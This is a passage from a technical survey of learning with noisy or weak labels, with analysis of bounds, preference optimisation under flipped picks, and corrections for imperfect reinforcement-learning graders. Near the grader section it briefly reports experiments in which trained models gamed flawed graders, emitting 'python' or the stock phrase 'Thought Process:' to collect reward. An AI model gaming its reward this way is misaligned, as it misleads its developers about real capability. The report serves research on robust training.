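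The Rademacher bound for this estimator grows in proportion to the largest weight. In one experiment, each of ten pools was 55 per cent one class and 5 per cent each of the other nine. With balanced test classes, the largest weight is 0.19. In a harder version, with 19 per cent of one class and 9 per cent of each of the others, the largest weight is 0.91, so both terms of the bound are almost five times as large.

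Flooding the unbiased estimate as a whole helped, but only about as much as early stopping. Tang and colleagues therefore set a separate level for each partial risk. If the classes don't overlap, a perfect classifier puts exactly a share $\theta_{mk}$ of pool $m$ in class $k$, so its partial zero–one risk is $1-\theta_{mk}$. Their objective is

$$\alpha\hat R(f)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{m,k}|w_{mk}|\,\big|\hat R^{01}_{mk}(f)-(1-\theta_{mk})\big| ,$$

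where $\hat R$ is the unbiased estimate and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The superscript marks zero–one loss. Because that loss has no useful gradient, the algorithm uses it only to decide the direction of each step and takes the gradient from cross-entropy. In effect, the second part penalises the network for predicting the wrong proportions in any pool.

These are the final test accuracies in per cent. "Main class" is the share of the most common class in each pool.

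| Data, main class | Unbiased | Absolute value | Early stopping | Flooding | Partial-risk targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 55% | 68.9 | 94.4 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, 19% | 17.5 | 46.8 | 79.1 | 72.3 | 94.2 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, 55% | 56.6 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 85.7 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, 19% | 15.4 | 38.2 | 53.4 | 52.8 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 55% | 42.6 | 42.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 19% | 13.2 | 23.5 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 30.8 |

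The flooding column is generous, since it reports whichever of three flood levels gave the lowest test error.

The partial-risk targets also clearly improved the best classifier found during training, unlike Lu and colleagues' corrections for two pools. In the harder MNIST experiment, accuracy at the best epoch was 81.3 per cent with the unbiased estimator and 94.4 per cent with the targets, so the known proportions seem to help the network learn as well as reduce overfitting late in training.

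Tang and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that their method was the best on every dataset and setting. With twenty pools of Kuzushiji-MNIST instead of ten, their method reached 73.6 per cent. A baseline that drops the unbiased estimate, matches average predictions to the known shares and adds a consistency penalty reached 79.7 per cent. Their theory doesn't show which approach is better, because the bound covers the minimiser of the unbiased estimate, not the minimiser of the new objective.

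### Dropping the unbiased estimate

In their unified framework, Zhang and colleagues keep only the targets. Divide the training data into groups, such as two unlabelled pools, or the confirmed positives and the unlabelled records. Let $\theta_s$ be the share of positives in group $s$ and $\omega_s$ the group's weight. For a loss whose values under the two labels add up to 1, the objective is

$$\tilde R(f)=\sum_s\omega_s\Big(\big|R_s^+(f)-(1-\theta_s)\big|+\big|R_s^-(f)-\theta_s\big|\Big).$$

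As before, $R_s^+$ and $R_s^-$ are the average losses over the group with every record labelled positive or negative. Under zero–one loss, $R_s^-$ is simply the share $q_s$ of the group that the classifier calls positive, and $R_s^+=1-q_s$. The two absolute values are then equal, and

$$\tilde R(f)=2\sum_s\omega_s\,|q_s-\theta_s| .$$

The objective only requires the classifier to predict the right proportion of positives in each group. The reversed steps that Kiryo and colleagues used in positive-unlabelled learning had much the same effect.

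The simplification also explains the result of an ablation that Zhang and colleagues offer as evidence for the absolute value. When they removed it, binary accuracy in their positive-unlabelled experiments fell to about 50 per cent, and accuracy fell to about a third with three classes and a fifth with five. With a loss of this kind, the two terms without absolute values are $h$ and $-h$. They cancel for every classifier, so the objective is always zero and the network has nothing to learn from. Chance accuracy is therefore expected, and it provides little evidence about overfitting.

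### The bound and the risk it controls

Let $L$ be the largest slope of the loss, $M$ its largest value, $n_s$ the size of group $s$ and $\mathcal G_y$ the class of score functions for label $y$. The generalisation theorem of Zhang and colleagues states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le2\sqrt2\sum_s\omega_s\sum_y\left(2L\,\mathfrak R_{n_s}(\mathcal G_y)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n_s}}\right).$$

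Each group contributes a capacity term and a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_s}$. The class shares don't appear on the right-hand side of the bound. By contrast, the bound for the two-pool estimator multiplies everything by coefficients that grow like $1/(\theta-\theta')$, where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the shares of positives in the two pools. Zhang and colleagues say their method avoids this amplification because it never inverts the system that mixes the classes.

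As written, the theorem bounds the true risk $R$, but this bound can't hold in general. Suppose the pools have shares of 0.5001 and 0.4999. Ten thousand records from each give almost no information about which kind of record is positive, so a learner can easily get every answer reversed. Yet the bound's right-hand side is the same as for shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

A bound of this form holds for $\tilde R$. Symmetrisation and contraction work as they did for flipped labels, and the absolute value adds no extra factor because it is 1-Lipschitz. For two pools, the published constants are more than large enough. The remaining step is to convert a small $\tilde R$ into a small classification error.

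### The amplification comes back

Suppose two pools of equal weight have positive shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and a classifier is wrong on a quarter of each class. It labels $0.6\times0.75+0.4\times0.25=55$ per cent of records positive in the first pool and 45 per cent in the second. Each share is off by 0.05, so the objective is only 0.10. If the shares were 0.525 and 0.475, the classifier would predict 51.25 and 48.75 per cent, and the objective would be four times smaller, at 0.025, even though the classifier would still be wrong on a quarter of each class.

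The general relation takes two lines. Let $e_+$ and $e_-$ be the average losses on positives and negatives. In each pool,

$$q_s-\theta_s=(1-\theta_s)\,e_--\theta_s\,e_+ .$$

Subtracting the equation for the first pool from that for the second leaves $(\theta-\theta')(e_++e_-)$ on the right. With balanced test classes, therefore,

$$R(f)=\frac{e_++e_-}{2}=\frac{(q_2-\theta')-(q_1-\theta)}{2(\theta-\theta')}\le\frac{\tilde R(f)}{2(\theta-\theta')} .$$

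For the classifier in the example, both sides equal 0.25 ($0.10/0.4$ and $0.025/0.1$). The middle expression is the old unbiased estimator in another form. The new objective adds absolute values and removes the division by $2(\theta-\theta')$, a constant factor that doesn't affect which classifier minimises the objective.

With two pools of 10,000 records, ramp loss, and a hypothesis class of complexity 0.01 that contains a zero-loss classifier, the bound on $\tilde R$ is 0.165 at 95 per cent confidence. The corresponding bound on the true risk is 0.14 for shares of 0.8 and 0.2, 0.41 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 1.65 for 0.525 and 0.475, which guarantees nothing because ramp loss is at most 1.

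The paper's experiments show the same difficulty. On MNIST, the error rises from 4.7 per cent with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 to 15.7 per cent with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, slightly more than threefold for pools a third as far apart. On Fashion-MNIST, it rises only from 4.0 to 5.7 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues brought the pools closer still, accuracy on MNIST dropped to near chance at differences below 0.05. They also prove that when a learner uses the difference between the pools to estimate how an average differs between positives and negatives, the sampling error grows by a factor of up to $1/(\theta-\theta')$. They describe the decline in accuracy as smooth degradation, and training did remain numerically stable, but it is the kind of decline that this amplification of sampling error would produce.

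### What realisability assumes

The theory behind the objective assumes *realisability*, meaning that the true label is a fixed function of the input, so a perfect classifier exists. If the hypothesis class contains a perfect classifier, that classifier's population objective is zero. Under zero–one loss with two different shares, only perfect classifiers achieve this. When the hypothesis class has no perfect classifier, or the labels overlap, the objective can rank the imperfect classifiers badly.

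The table compares a classifier that misclassifies 25 per cent of each class with one that misclassifies 10 per cent of positives and no negatives. When the test classes are balanced, the classifiers' risks are 0.25 and 0.05.

| Shares of positives | Objective at risk 0.25 | Objective at risk 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

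In the last row, the classifier with five times the error rate scores better on the objective. This happens because equal error rates in the two classes nearly cancel when a pool is close to half positive, while errors of one kind shift the predicted proportion directly. The unbiased estimator would average 0.25 and 0.05 in every row. More data wouldn't change the ranking, because the table compares population values.

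### A memorising classifier can still reach zero

Even when a perfect classifier exists, a flexible class contains many others that do equally well on the sample. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and 10,000 records in each pool, a classifier that labels any 6,000 records in the first pool and any 4,000 in the second as positive has a training objective of exactly zero, but it may do no better than guessing on new records. A perfect classifier usually has a slightly higher training objective, about 0.008 on average, because randomly drawn pools rarely contain exactly 60 and 40 per cent positives.

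The objective penalises a rule that memorises which pool each record came from, giving it a value of 0.8, whereas the unbiased estimator gives it $-2$. But it does not penalise rules that match the proportions by accident, and only the capacity term in the bound accounts for those. For a class that can fit any signs, the complexity is 1 and the bound is about 5.8, although the objective can never exceed 1.2 at these shares.

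When the pools have very similar class proportions, training probably fails more because of the model's capacity than because of a shortage of records. With 10,000 records in each pool, a difference of 0.05 in their shares of positives is about seven standard deviations, so a learner that had already sorted the images into the two correct groups could identify the positive group with almost complete certainty. The hard part is finding those groups among the many divisions of the images that fit the proportions nearly as well.

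As in the earlier settings, networks usually find a sensible division first. Zhang and colleagues report smoother training and less decline in late epochs than with the absolute-value correction for two pools. They also found that the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the pools grew. This matches the rate in the bound, but the comparison leaves out all constants, and it is through the constants that the class shares make the bound worse.

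### When the class priors are wrong

If the learner uses estimated shares $\hat\theta_s$ instead of the true ones, only the targets move. For the binary objective, this changes $\tilde R(f)$ by at most

$$2\sum_s\omega_s\,|\hat\theta_s-\theta_s|$$

for every classifier $f$. Zhang and colleagues add a term of this kind to their bound, in a version for any number of classes. They state this theorem explicitly for $\tilde R$, not for the true risk. Their proof needs the term twice, once for the trained classifier and once for the best one, though the published theorem counts it only once.

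They stress that the term is a simple addition "without the identifiability-driven amplification" of older methods. This is true of $\tilde R$, but converting to true risk brings the amplification back here as well. Suppose the true shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the learner assumes 0.58 and 0.42. A classifier that is wrong on 10 per cent of each class predicts exactly the assumed proportions and has an objective of zero, while the perfect classifier has an objective of 0.04. If the true shares are 0.525 and 0.475 and the learner assumes 0.505 and 0.495, the errors in the shares are the same size and the added term is still 0.04, but a classifier that is wrong on 40 per cent of each class now has an objective of zero.

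Both examples make the pools look more alike than they are. The paper's robustness test instead widened the assumed difference by multiplying the true priors on MNIST by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Accuracy barely changed, while the network found more of the positives and raised more false alarms. A learner trained to predict too many positives in both pools should behave this way, but the test leaves out the more dangerous error of making the pools look too similar. Tang and colleagues changed every entry of their matrix by 1, 3 or 5 per cent and also saw little effect.

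### Results against earlier methods

Zhang and colleagues compared their objective against two earlier corrections, clipping and the absolute value, on two pools of 10,000 images each. They treated odd classes as positive and even classes as negative, which makes the standard test sets roughly balanced. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, and "earlier" refers to the better of the two corrections.

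| Shares of positives | MNIST, new | MNIST, earlier | CIFAR-10, new | CIFAR-10, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 92.8 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 93.0 | 82.7 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 60.4 | 64.2 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 76.0 | 67.4 | 58.4 | 61.2 |

The large gains on MNIST all occur where the two shares are not symmetric around one half. For 0.8 and 0.2 the methods perform about equally well, and for 0.6 and 0.4 the earlier ones do slightly better. A likely cause is the class prior of the test data, which the earlier estimators need and the new objective doesn't. If the experiments set it to the average share of the two pools, for example, it would be right for the symmetric pairs and wrong for all the others. Avoiding amplification can't explain the gains, because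 the earlier methods did worse with shares of 0.6 and 0.2, where the factor is 2.5, than with 0.6 and 0.4, where it is 5. The comparison also leaves out the leaky correction, which did best in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

On positive-unlabelled data with a class prior of 0.1, the differences were small. The new objective scored 96.1 per cent on MNIST against 95.8 for the non-negative estimator, and 70.1 against 70.3 on CIFAR-10. The largest gain was on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the new objective scored 91.0 against 87.0. However, the non-negative estimator's results on SVHN varied by about 4 points between runs.

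With several pools, the gains over partial-risk regularisation look much larger. On MNIST, the newer method scored 98.5 per cent against 81.3 with three classes, and 97.4 against 92.8 with five. Oddly, the older method did better with five classes than with three on four of the five datasets. Tang and colleagues themselves reached 97.0 per cent on MNIST with all ten classes. The two objectives also have the same targets, so the 17-point gap is more likely to reflect how the older method was tuned, or the class shares in the pools, than a fundamental difference between the methods.

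The objective had no advantage for labels attached to single images. With one complementary label per MNIST image, it scored 92.3 per cent, compared with 93.4 for the standard complementary loss. With *partial labels*, where each image has a set of candidate classes that includes the correct one, it scored 97.5, compared with 97.7 for the best competitor. The network trained with it on partial labels also had much less reliable confidence, which differed from its accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for that competitor.

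## Language models trained on noisy preferences and noisy graders

Flipped labels also occur in language model training. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the language model learns to make preferred answers more likely. Some picks are wrong, because annotators make mistakes or the two answers are almost equally good. A wrong pick is a flipped binary label, so the correction for flipped labels applies directly.

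### An unbiased preference loss

A common form of preference training is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred answer $a_w$ and a rejected answer $a_l$ to a prompt $s$, it computes a margin

$$m=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w|s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a_w|s)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l|s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a_l|s)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ are the probabilities under the model being trained and the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is logistic, $\ell(m)=\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

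Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each pick with a known probability $\rho<1/2$. Reversing a pick changes $m$ to $-m$, so the corrected loss for flipped labels becomes

$$\tilde\ell(m)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(m)-\rho\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\rho}.$$

Averaged over the random reversals, it equals the DPO loss on the true order, by the same argument as in classification.

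The correction also changes the gradient from each pair. Under DPO, the gradient with respect to the margin $m$ has size $1/(1+e^m)$, which shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The corrected loss adds a constant $\rho/(1-2\rho)$ to this size. With 40 per cent of picks reversed, the gradient therefore never falls below 2 in size, even on reversed pairs, where it moves the model in the wrong direction. Over many similar pairs the errors cancel, but a model that can fit each pair separately can lower the loss without limit, as in classification.

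An older heuristic, conservative DPO, uses the loss $(1-\rho)\ell(m)+\rho\ell(-m)$. This loss is biased, but for a single pair it is lowest at a margin of $\ln[(1-\rho)/\rho]$, or 0.41 when $\rho=0.4$, so minimising it does not push the margin towards infinity.

### A bound that depends on dimension

Chowdhury and colleagues prove their main guarantee for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ fixed features, apart from the normalising term. This resembles retraining only the last layer of a network. If the training pairs cover all the feature directions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

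$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\hat\Sigma}\le\frac{C}{\gamma\beta(1-2\rho)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the best parameters, $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the model's preference scores over the training pairs. A further theorem converts it into a bound on lost reward, which also depends on how well the starting model's answers cover the features.

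The proof uses the curvature of the loss where the earlier proofs used Rademacher complexity. It first multiplies the corrected loss by $1-2\rho$, which doesn't change its minimiser. Each pair's weight in the gradient at $\theta^*$ then has mean zero and magnitude at most 1, so sampling noise moves the gradient by about $\beta\sqrt{d/n}$. The curvature is at least $\gamma\beta^2(1-2\rho)$, and dividing the gradient's movement by this curvature gives the bound. Flips flatten the rescaled loss around its minimum, so the same noise moves the minimiser further. The bound grows by the same factor, $1/(1-2\rho)$, as in classification.

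The constant $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function. If $\beta$ times the largest score is 1, then $1/\gamma$ is about 57. For a neural network trained in full, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove, so the guarantee is not very informative about ordinary fine-tuning.

### Experiments and later methods

Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The model wrote four reviews for each opening, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept pairs with a clear winner, reversed 40 per cent of the preferences and trained on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for the corrected loss, which matched DPO trained on clean preferences. When they trained a separate reward model first, the correction raised the final reward from 0.78 to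 0.94.

These runs hardly test memorisation, because a thousand steps with 16 pairs each amount to only 1.6 passes through the data. The image networks that collapsed had trained for hundreds of passes.

The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, whose true error rate is unknown. Of the four error rates assumed, 0.1 worked best. A judge model compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the data. The table gives the percentage improvement over the starting model in how often the judge preferred the model's answers.

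| Model | DPO | Conservative | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Later methods estimate which picks are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each pair as clean, reversed or tied, and uses the model's margin to weight the three possibilities. It had the highest mean win rate among the robust methods compared, over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a single flip rate treats every comparison alike. They give each pair a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed) and learn the weights along with the model. Their win rate did not fall as the share of reversed picks rose from 10 to 30 per cent, and it exceeded that of DPO trained on clean picks.

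Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on this approach. Even with the true margin $m$ and a prior probability of one half that a pick is reversed, any learner will misjudge whether it is reversed with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, which is 12 per cent at a margin of 2. In practice the margins come from the trained model, and pairs whose pick matches the model's ranking keep full weight. A reversed pick that the model has already memorised would therefore be treated as reliable.

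Reversals may also follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested reversals that depended on the length of the answers, which no single rate describes. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose margins are easily disturbed, without modelling the noise. It was more accurate than dedicated noise-robust methods under both random and length-dependent reversals.

### Correcting the reward from an imperfect grader

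Developers often use reinforcement learning with an automatic grader for mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a question, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The most widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the mean reward for the question's group of answers from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

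Graders can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that a rule-based grader rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on one maths benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model grader rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

Let $\rho_{\rm rej}$ be the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and $\rho_{\rm acc}$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With $J=1-\rho_{\rm rej}-\rho_{\rm acc}$, the average observed reward is $\rho_{\rm acc}$ for a wrong answer and $\rho_{\rm acc}+J$ for a correct one. The *backward correction* undoes this:

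$$\hat r=\frac{r-\rho_{\rm acc}}{1-\rho_{\rm rej}-\rho_{\rm acc}} .$$

If the grader rejects 20 per cent of correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, $J=0.7$. An accepted answer then gets a reward of $0.9/0.7\approx1.29$ instead of 1, and a rejected answer gets $-0.1/0.7\approx-0.14$ instead of 0. The average reward is $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$ for a correct answer and $0.1\times1.286-0.9\times0.143=0$ for a wrong one.

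GRPO cancels this correction when it divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If the grader accepts four answers out of eight, the raw rewards lie 0.5 above or below their mean and the corrected rewards lie 0.71 above or below theirs, but both become $+1$ and $-1$ after the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. It also uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing.

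In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every centred reward by $1/J$, here 1.43. Training also penalises moving away from the starting model. An uncorrected run with 0.7 times the penalty and steps 1.43 times as large would make the same updates, so a single pair of error rates cannot be used to identify which marks are less reliable.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a backward correction and a *forward* one that needs only $\rho_{\rm rej}$. The forward correction reweights the updates so that their average direction is right. One choice of weights is $\rho_{\rm rej}$ for accepted answers and $\rho_{\rm rej}-1$ for rejected ones, or 0.2 and $-0.8$ in the example. Correct answers then get an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and wrong answers get $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$.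 Adding 0.7 to every weight would make these averages 0.7 and 0 without changing the average update, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. The average update therefore points the same way as with a perfect grader, at 70 per cent of the strength, and the correction doesn't require dividing by $J$.

### What the corrections achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues tested a grader with the same error rates as in the example and a much worse one. The table gives final accuracy in per cent with Dr. GRPO. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. "10/20" means the grader accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones.

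| Model and test | Perfect grader | 10/20, uncorrected | 10/20, corrected | 30/40, uncorrected | 30/40, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

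The correction helped in every case, though the results were usually still worse than with a perfect grader. Llama-3.2-1B, however, did better with a corrected noisy grader than with a perfect one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser. The average update is the same in both runs, so the better result must come from the extra noise or from variation between runs.

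Another of their experiments suggests how large that variation is. With real reward models as graders, they trained Qwen3-0.6B by GRPO with no correction and with the backward correction, which GRPO cancels. The updates should be identical, yet accuracy was 76.5 per cent without the correction and 72.8 with it. By their own algebra, the drop can only reflect chance or details of the code, though they take it as evidence that the standard deviation needs adjusting too. The gains of about 2 points for this model with Dr. GRPO and real reward models are therefore weak evidence for the correction. The largest gain, from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B, is more convincing. On programming problems, with a grader that accepted 53 per cent of wrong answers, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for the other.

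Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it when the grader's false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real graders, Cai and colleagues' corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward.

### Fresh answers in place of a fixed training set

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at each step, so a grader that errs at random misgrades different answers each time. The model therefore has no fixed set of wrong labels to memorise. Chou and colleagues similarly avoided a fixed set by drawing new complementary labels in every epoch.

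Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training with so many samples that chance averages out. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer to a given question, GRPO changes it at the rate

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If $J>0$, errors die out. If $J=0$, nothing is learned, and if $J<0$, wrong answers take over. Experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems showed the same change of direction at $J=0$.

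Rad and colleagues conclude that noise slows learning but does not change its final result, and that $J=0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps. Their equation implies a larger slowdown near the end, because false rejections keep $\sigma(p)$ from shrinking as the model improves. With the grader in the example, a model that starts with half its answers wrong takes 1.7 times as long to reach a 10 per cent error rate as it would with a perfect grader. It takes about three times as long to reach 1 per cent, and about nine times as long to reach 0.1 per cent.

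The prediction of an equal final result also fails when training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise then lowers the accuracy at which training settles. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with artificial grader errors, and found that the accuracy gap persisted when the models sampled many more answers per question.

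### Errors that repeat

Fresh sampling doesn't help if the grader's answer key is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the key lists 15. The grader then rejects every correct answer, so $\rho_{\rm rej}=1$ for that question and $J=-\rho_{\rm acc}$. If the model never writes 15, every answer gets 0 and there is no update. If it sometimes writes 15, training reinforces that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) also distinguishes wrong keys that the model can produce from those it can't.

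In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used wrong answer keys of the harmful kind, taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. Earlier work had found that such keys did little damage, but Zhu and Kang showed that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong keys were right. After they removed these, training only on wrong keys led to MATH-500 accuracy 9 points lower than training on correct keys.

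With half the answer keys wrong, forward correction did no better than plain GRPO, even when it used the true noise rates. This is because $J$ is 1 for questions with a correct key and at most zero for the others, and a correction based on overall rates can't reverse the updates for one group of questions while leaving the rest unchanged.

Naturally occurring errors gave the same result. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database-query problems from a standard training set and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original problems were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected set, and forward correction did not consistently improve accuracy.

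### Error rates that change during training

A grader's error rates depend on the answers it grades, and those answers change as the model learns. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based graders rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, and that this share rose when stronger models wrote the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent from strong ones. Both results compare different models, and nobody has yet directly tracked such a change in error rates through a training run with reference answers.

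Error rates measured once can therefore go out of date. Suppose the grader in the example comes to accept 50 per cent of wrong answers while the correction still uses 10. A wrong answer then receives an average reward of $0.5\times1.286-0.5\times0.143=0.57$ and a correct one still receives 1, so the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.43. Above 80 per cent acceptance, wrong answers receive a higher average reward than correct ones. El Mansouri and colleagues measured their rates before training, on wrong answers made by altering correct ones, so the rates may not fit the model's own mistakes even at the start.

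Cai and colleagues update their estimate of one of the two rates, $\rho_{\rm rej}$, during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the answers that the rule-based grader rejects. *TinyV* (2025) also rechecks rejected answers, but uses the result to correct the reward, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points according to Gupta and Joshi. Neither method detects wrong answers that the grader accepts.

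Those can do the most damage, because a model can learn to produce them. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. In another, the grader was a language model that stock opening phrases could fool, and by the end of training 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". A flaw like this may affect few answers at first, so the measured $\rho_{\rm acc}$ can start small. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the backward or forward correction against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

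## How large the bounds are for deep networks

All the Rademacher bounds above multiply an amplification factor by the complexity of a class of classifiers. For deep networks, the size of that complexity determines whether the bounds explain the overfitting or only match its direction. In their study of complementary labels, Chou and colleagues argued that guarantees about unlimited data mean little for finite samples, especially in deep learning.

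### Complexity from weight norms

A network with $k$ layers computes $x\mapsto W_k\,\phi(W_{k-1}\cdots\phi(W_1x))$, where each $W_j$ is a matrix of weights and $\phi$ replaces negative entries with zero. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose layer $j$ has a Frobenius norm of at most $M_j$ and no input is longer than $r$. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove that

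$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S\le\frac{r\,\big(\sqrt{2k\ln2}+1\big)\prod_{j=1}^kM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

For linear functions, the corresponding bound was $Br/\sqrt n$. For deep networks, the product of the layer norms replaces $B$, and depth adds a factor that grows like $\sqrt k$.

Earlier proofs removed one layer at a time by contraction. Each step cost a factor of 2, so the bound grew like $2^k$. Golowich and colleagues remove the layers inside an exponential. Let $Z$ be the supremum of $\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)$ over the class, and write $M$ for the product of the norm limits. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb E Z\le\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}$. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but this factor now sits inside the logarithm:

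$$\mathbb E Z\le\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(2^k\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda M\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|}\Big)\le\frac{k\ln2}{\lambda}+Mr\sqrt n+\frac{\lambda M^2r^2n}{2}.$$

The last step holds because the length of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$ is at most $r\sqrt n$ on average and is rarely much larger than its average. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2k\ln 2}/(Mr\sqrt n)$ to minimise the bound and dividing by $n$ gives the theorem. The depth factor is 3.6 instead of 32 for five layers, and 7.7 instead of about four billion for 32 layers.

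Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $rM/\sqrt n$ on the complexity of the class, so no better proof could remove the product of norms.

### A five-layer network and two unlabelled pools

Lu and colleagues inserted this result into their 2020 bound for two unlabelled pools. With a correction function of slope 1, such as clipping or the absolute value, the capacity term becomes

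$$8L\,r\,\big(\sqrt{2k\ln2}+1\big)\prod_{j=1}^kM_j\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{c+d}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right).$$

Take five layers of norm 10, inputs of length 10, and a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and has slope 1. Let each pool hold 30,000 records, with positive shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and balanced test classes. Then $a+b=c+d=2.5$, and the term is

$$8\times10\times3.63\times10^5\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{30{,}000}}\approx840{,}000 .$$

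The risk can't exceed 1, so the bound is *vacuous*, meaning it rules out no possible value of the risk. Sampling noise adds only 0.07 at 95 per cent confidence. Each pool would need about $2\times10^{16}$ records to bring the capacity term down to 1.

The table shows the same calculation for smaller norms and easier labels. "Correct labels" means one pool is entirely positive and the other entirely negative.

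| Class | Correct labels | Shares 0.8 and 0.2 | Shares 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, norm 1 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| Five layers of norm 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Five layers of norm 2 | 54 | 90 | 270 |
| Five layers of norm 10 | 168,000 | 280,000 | 840,000 |

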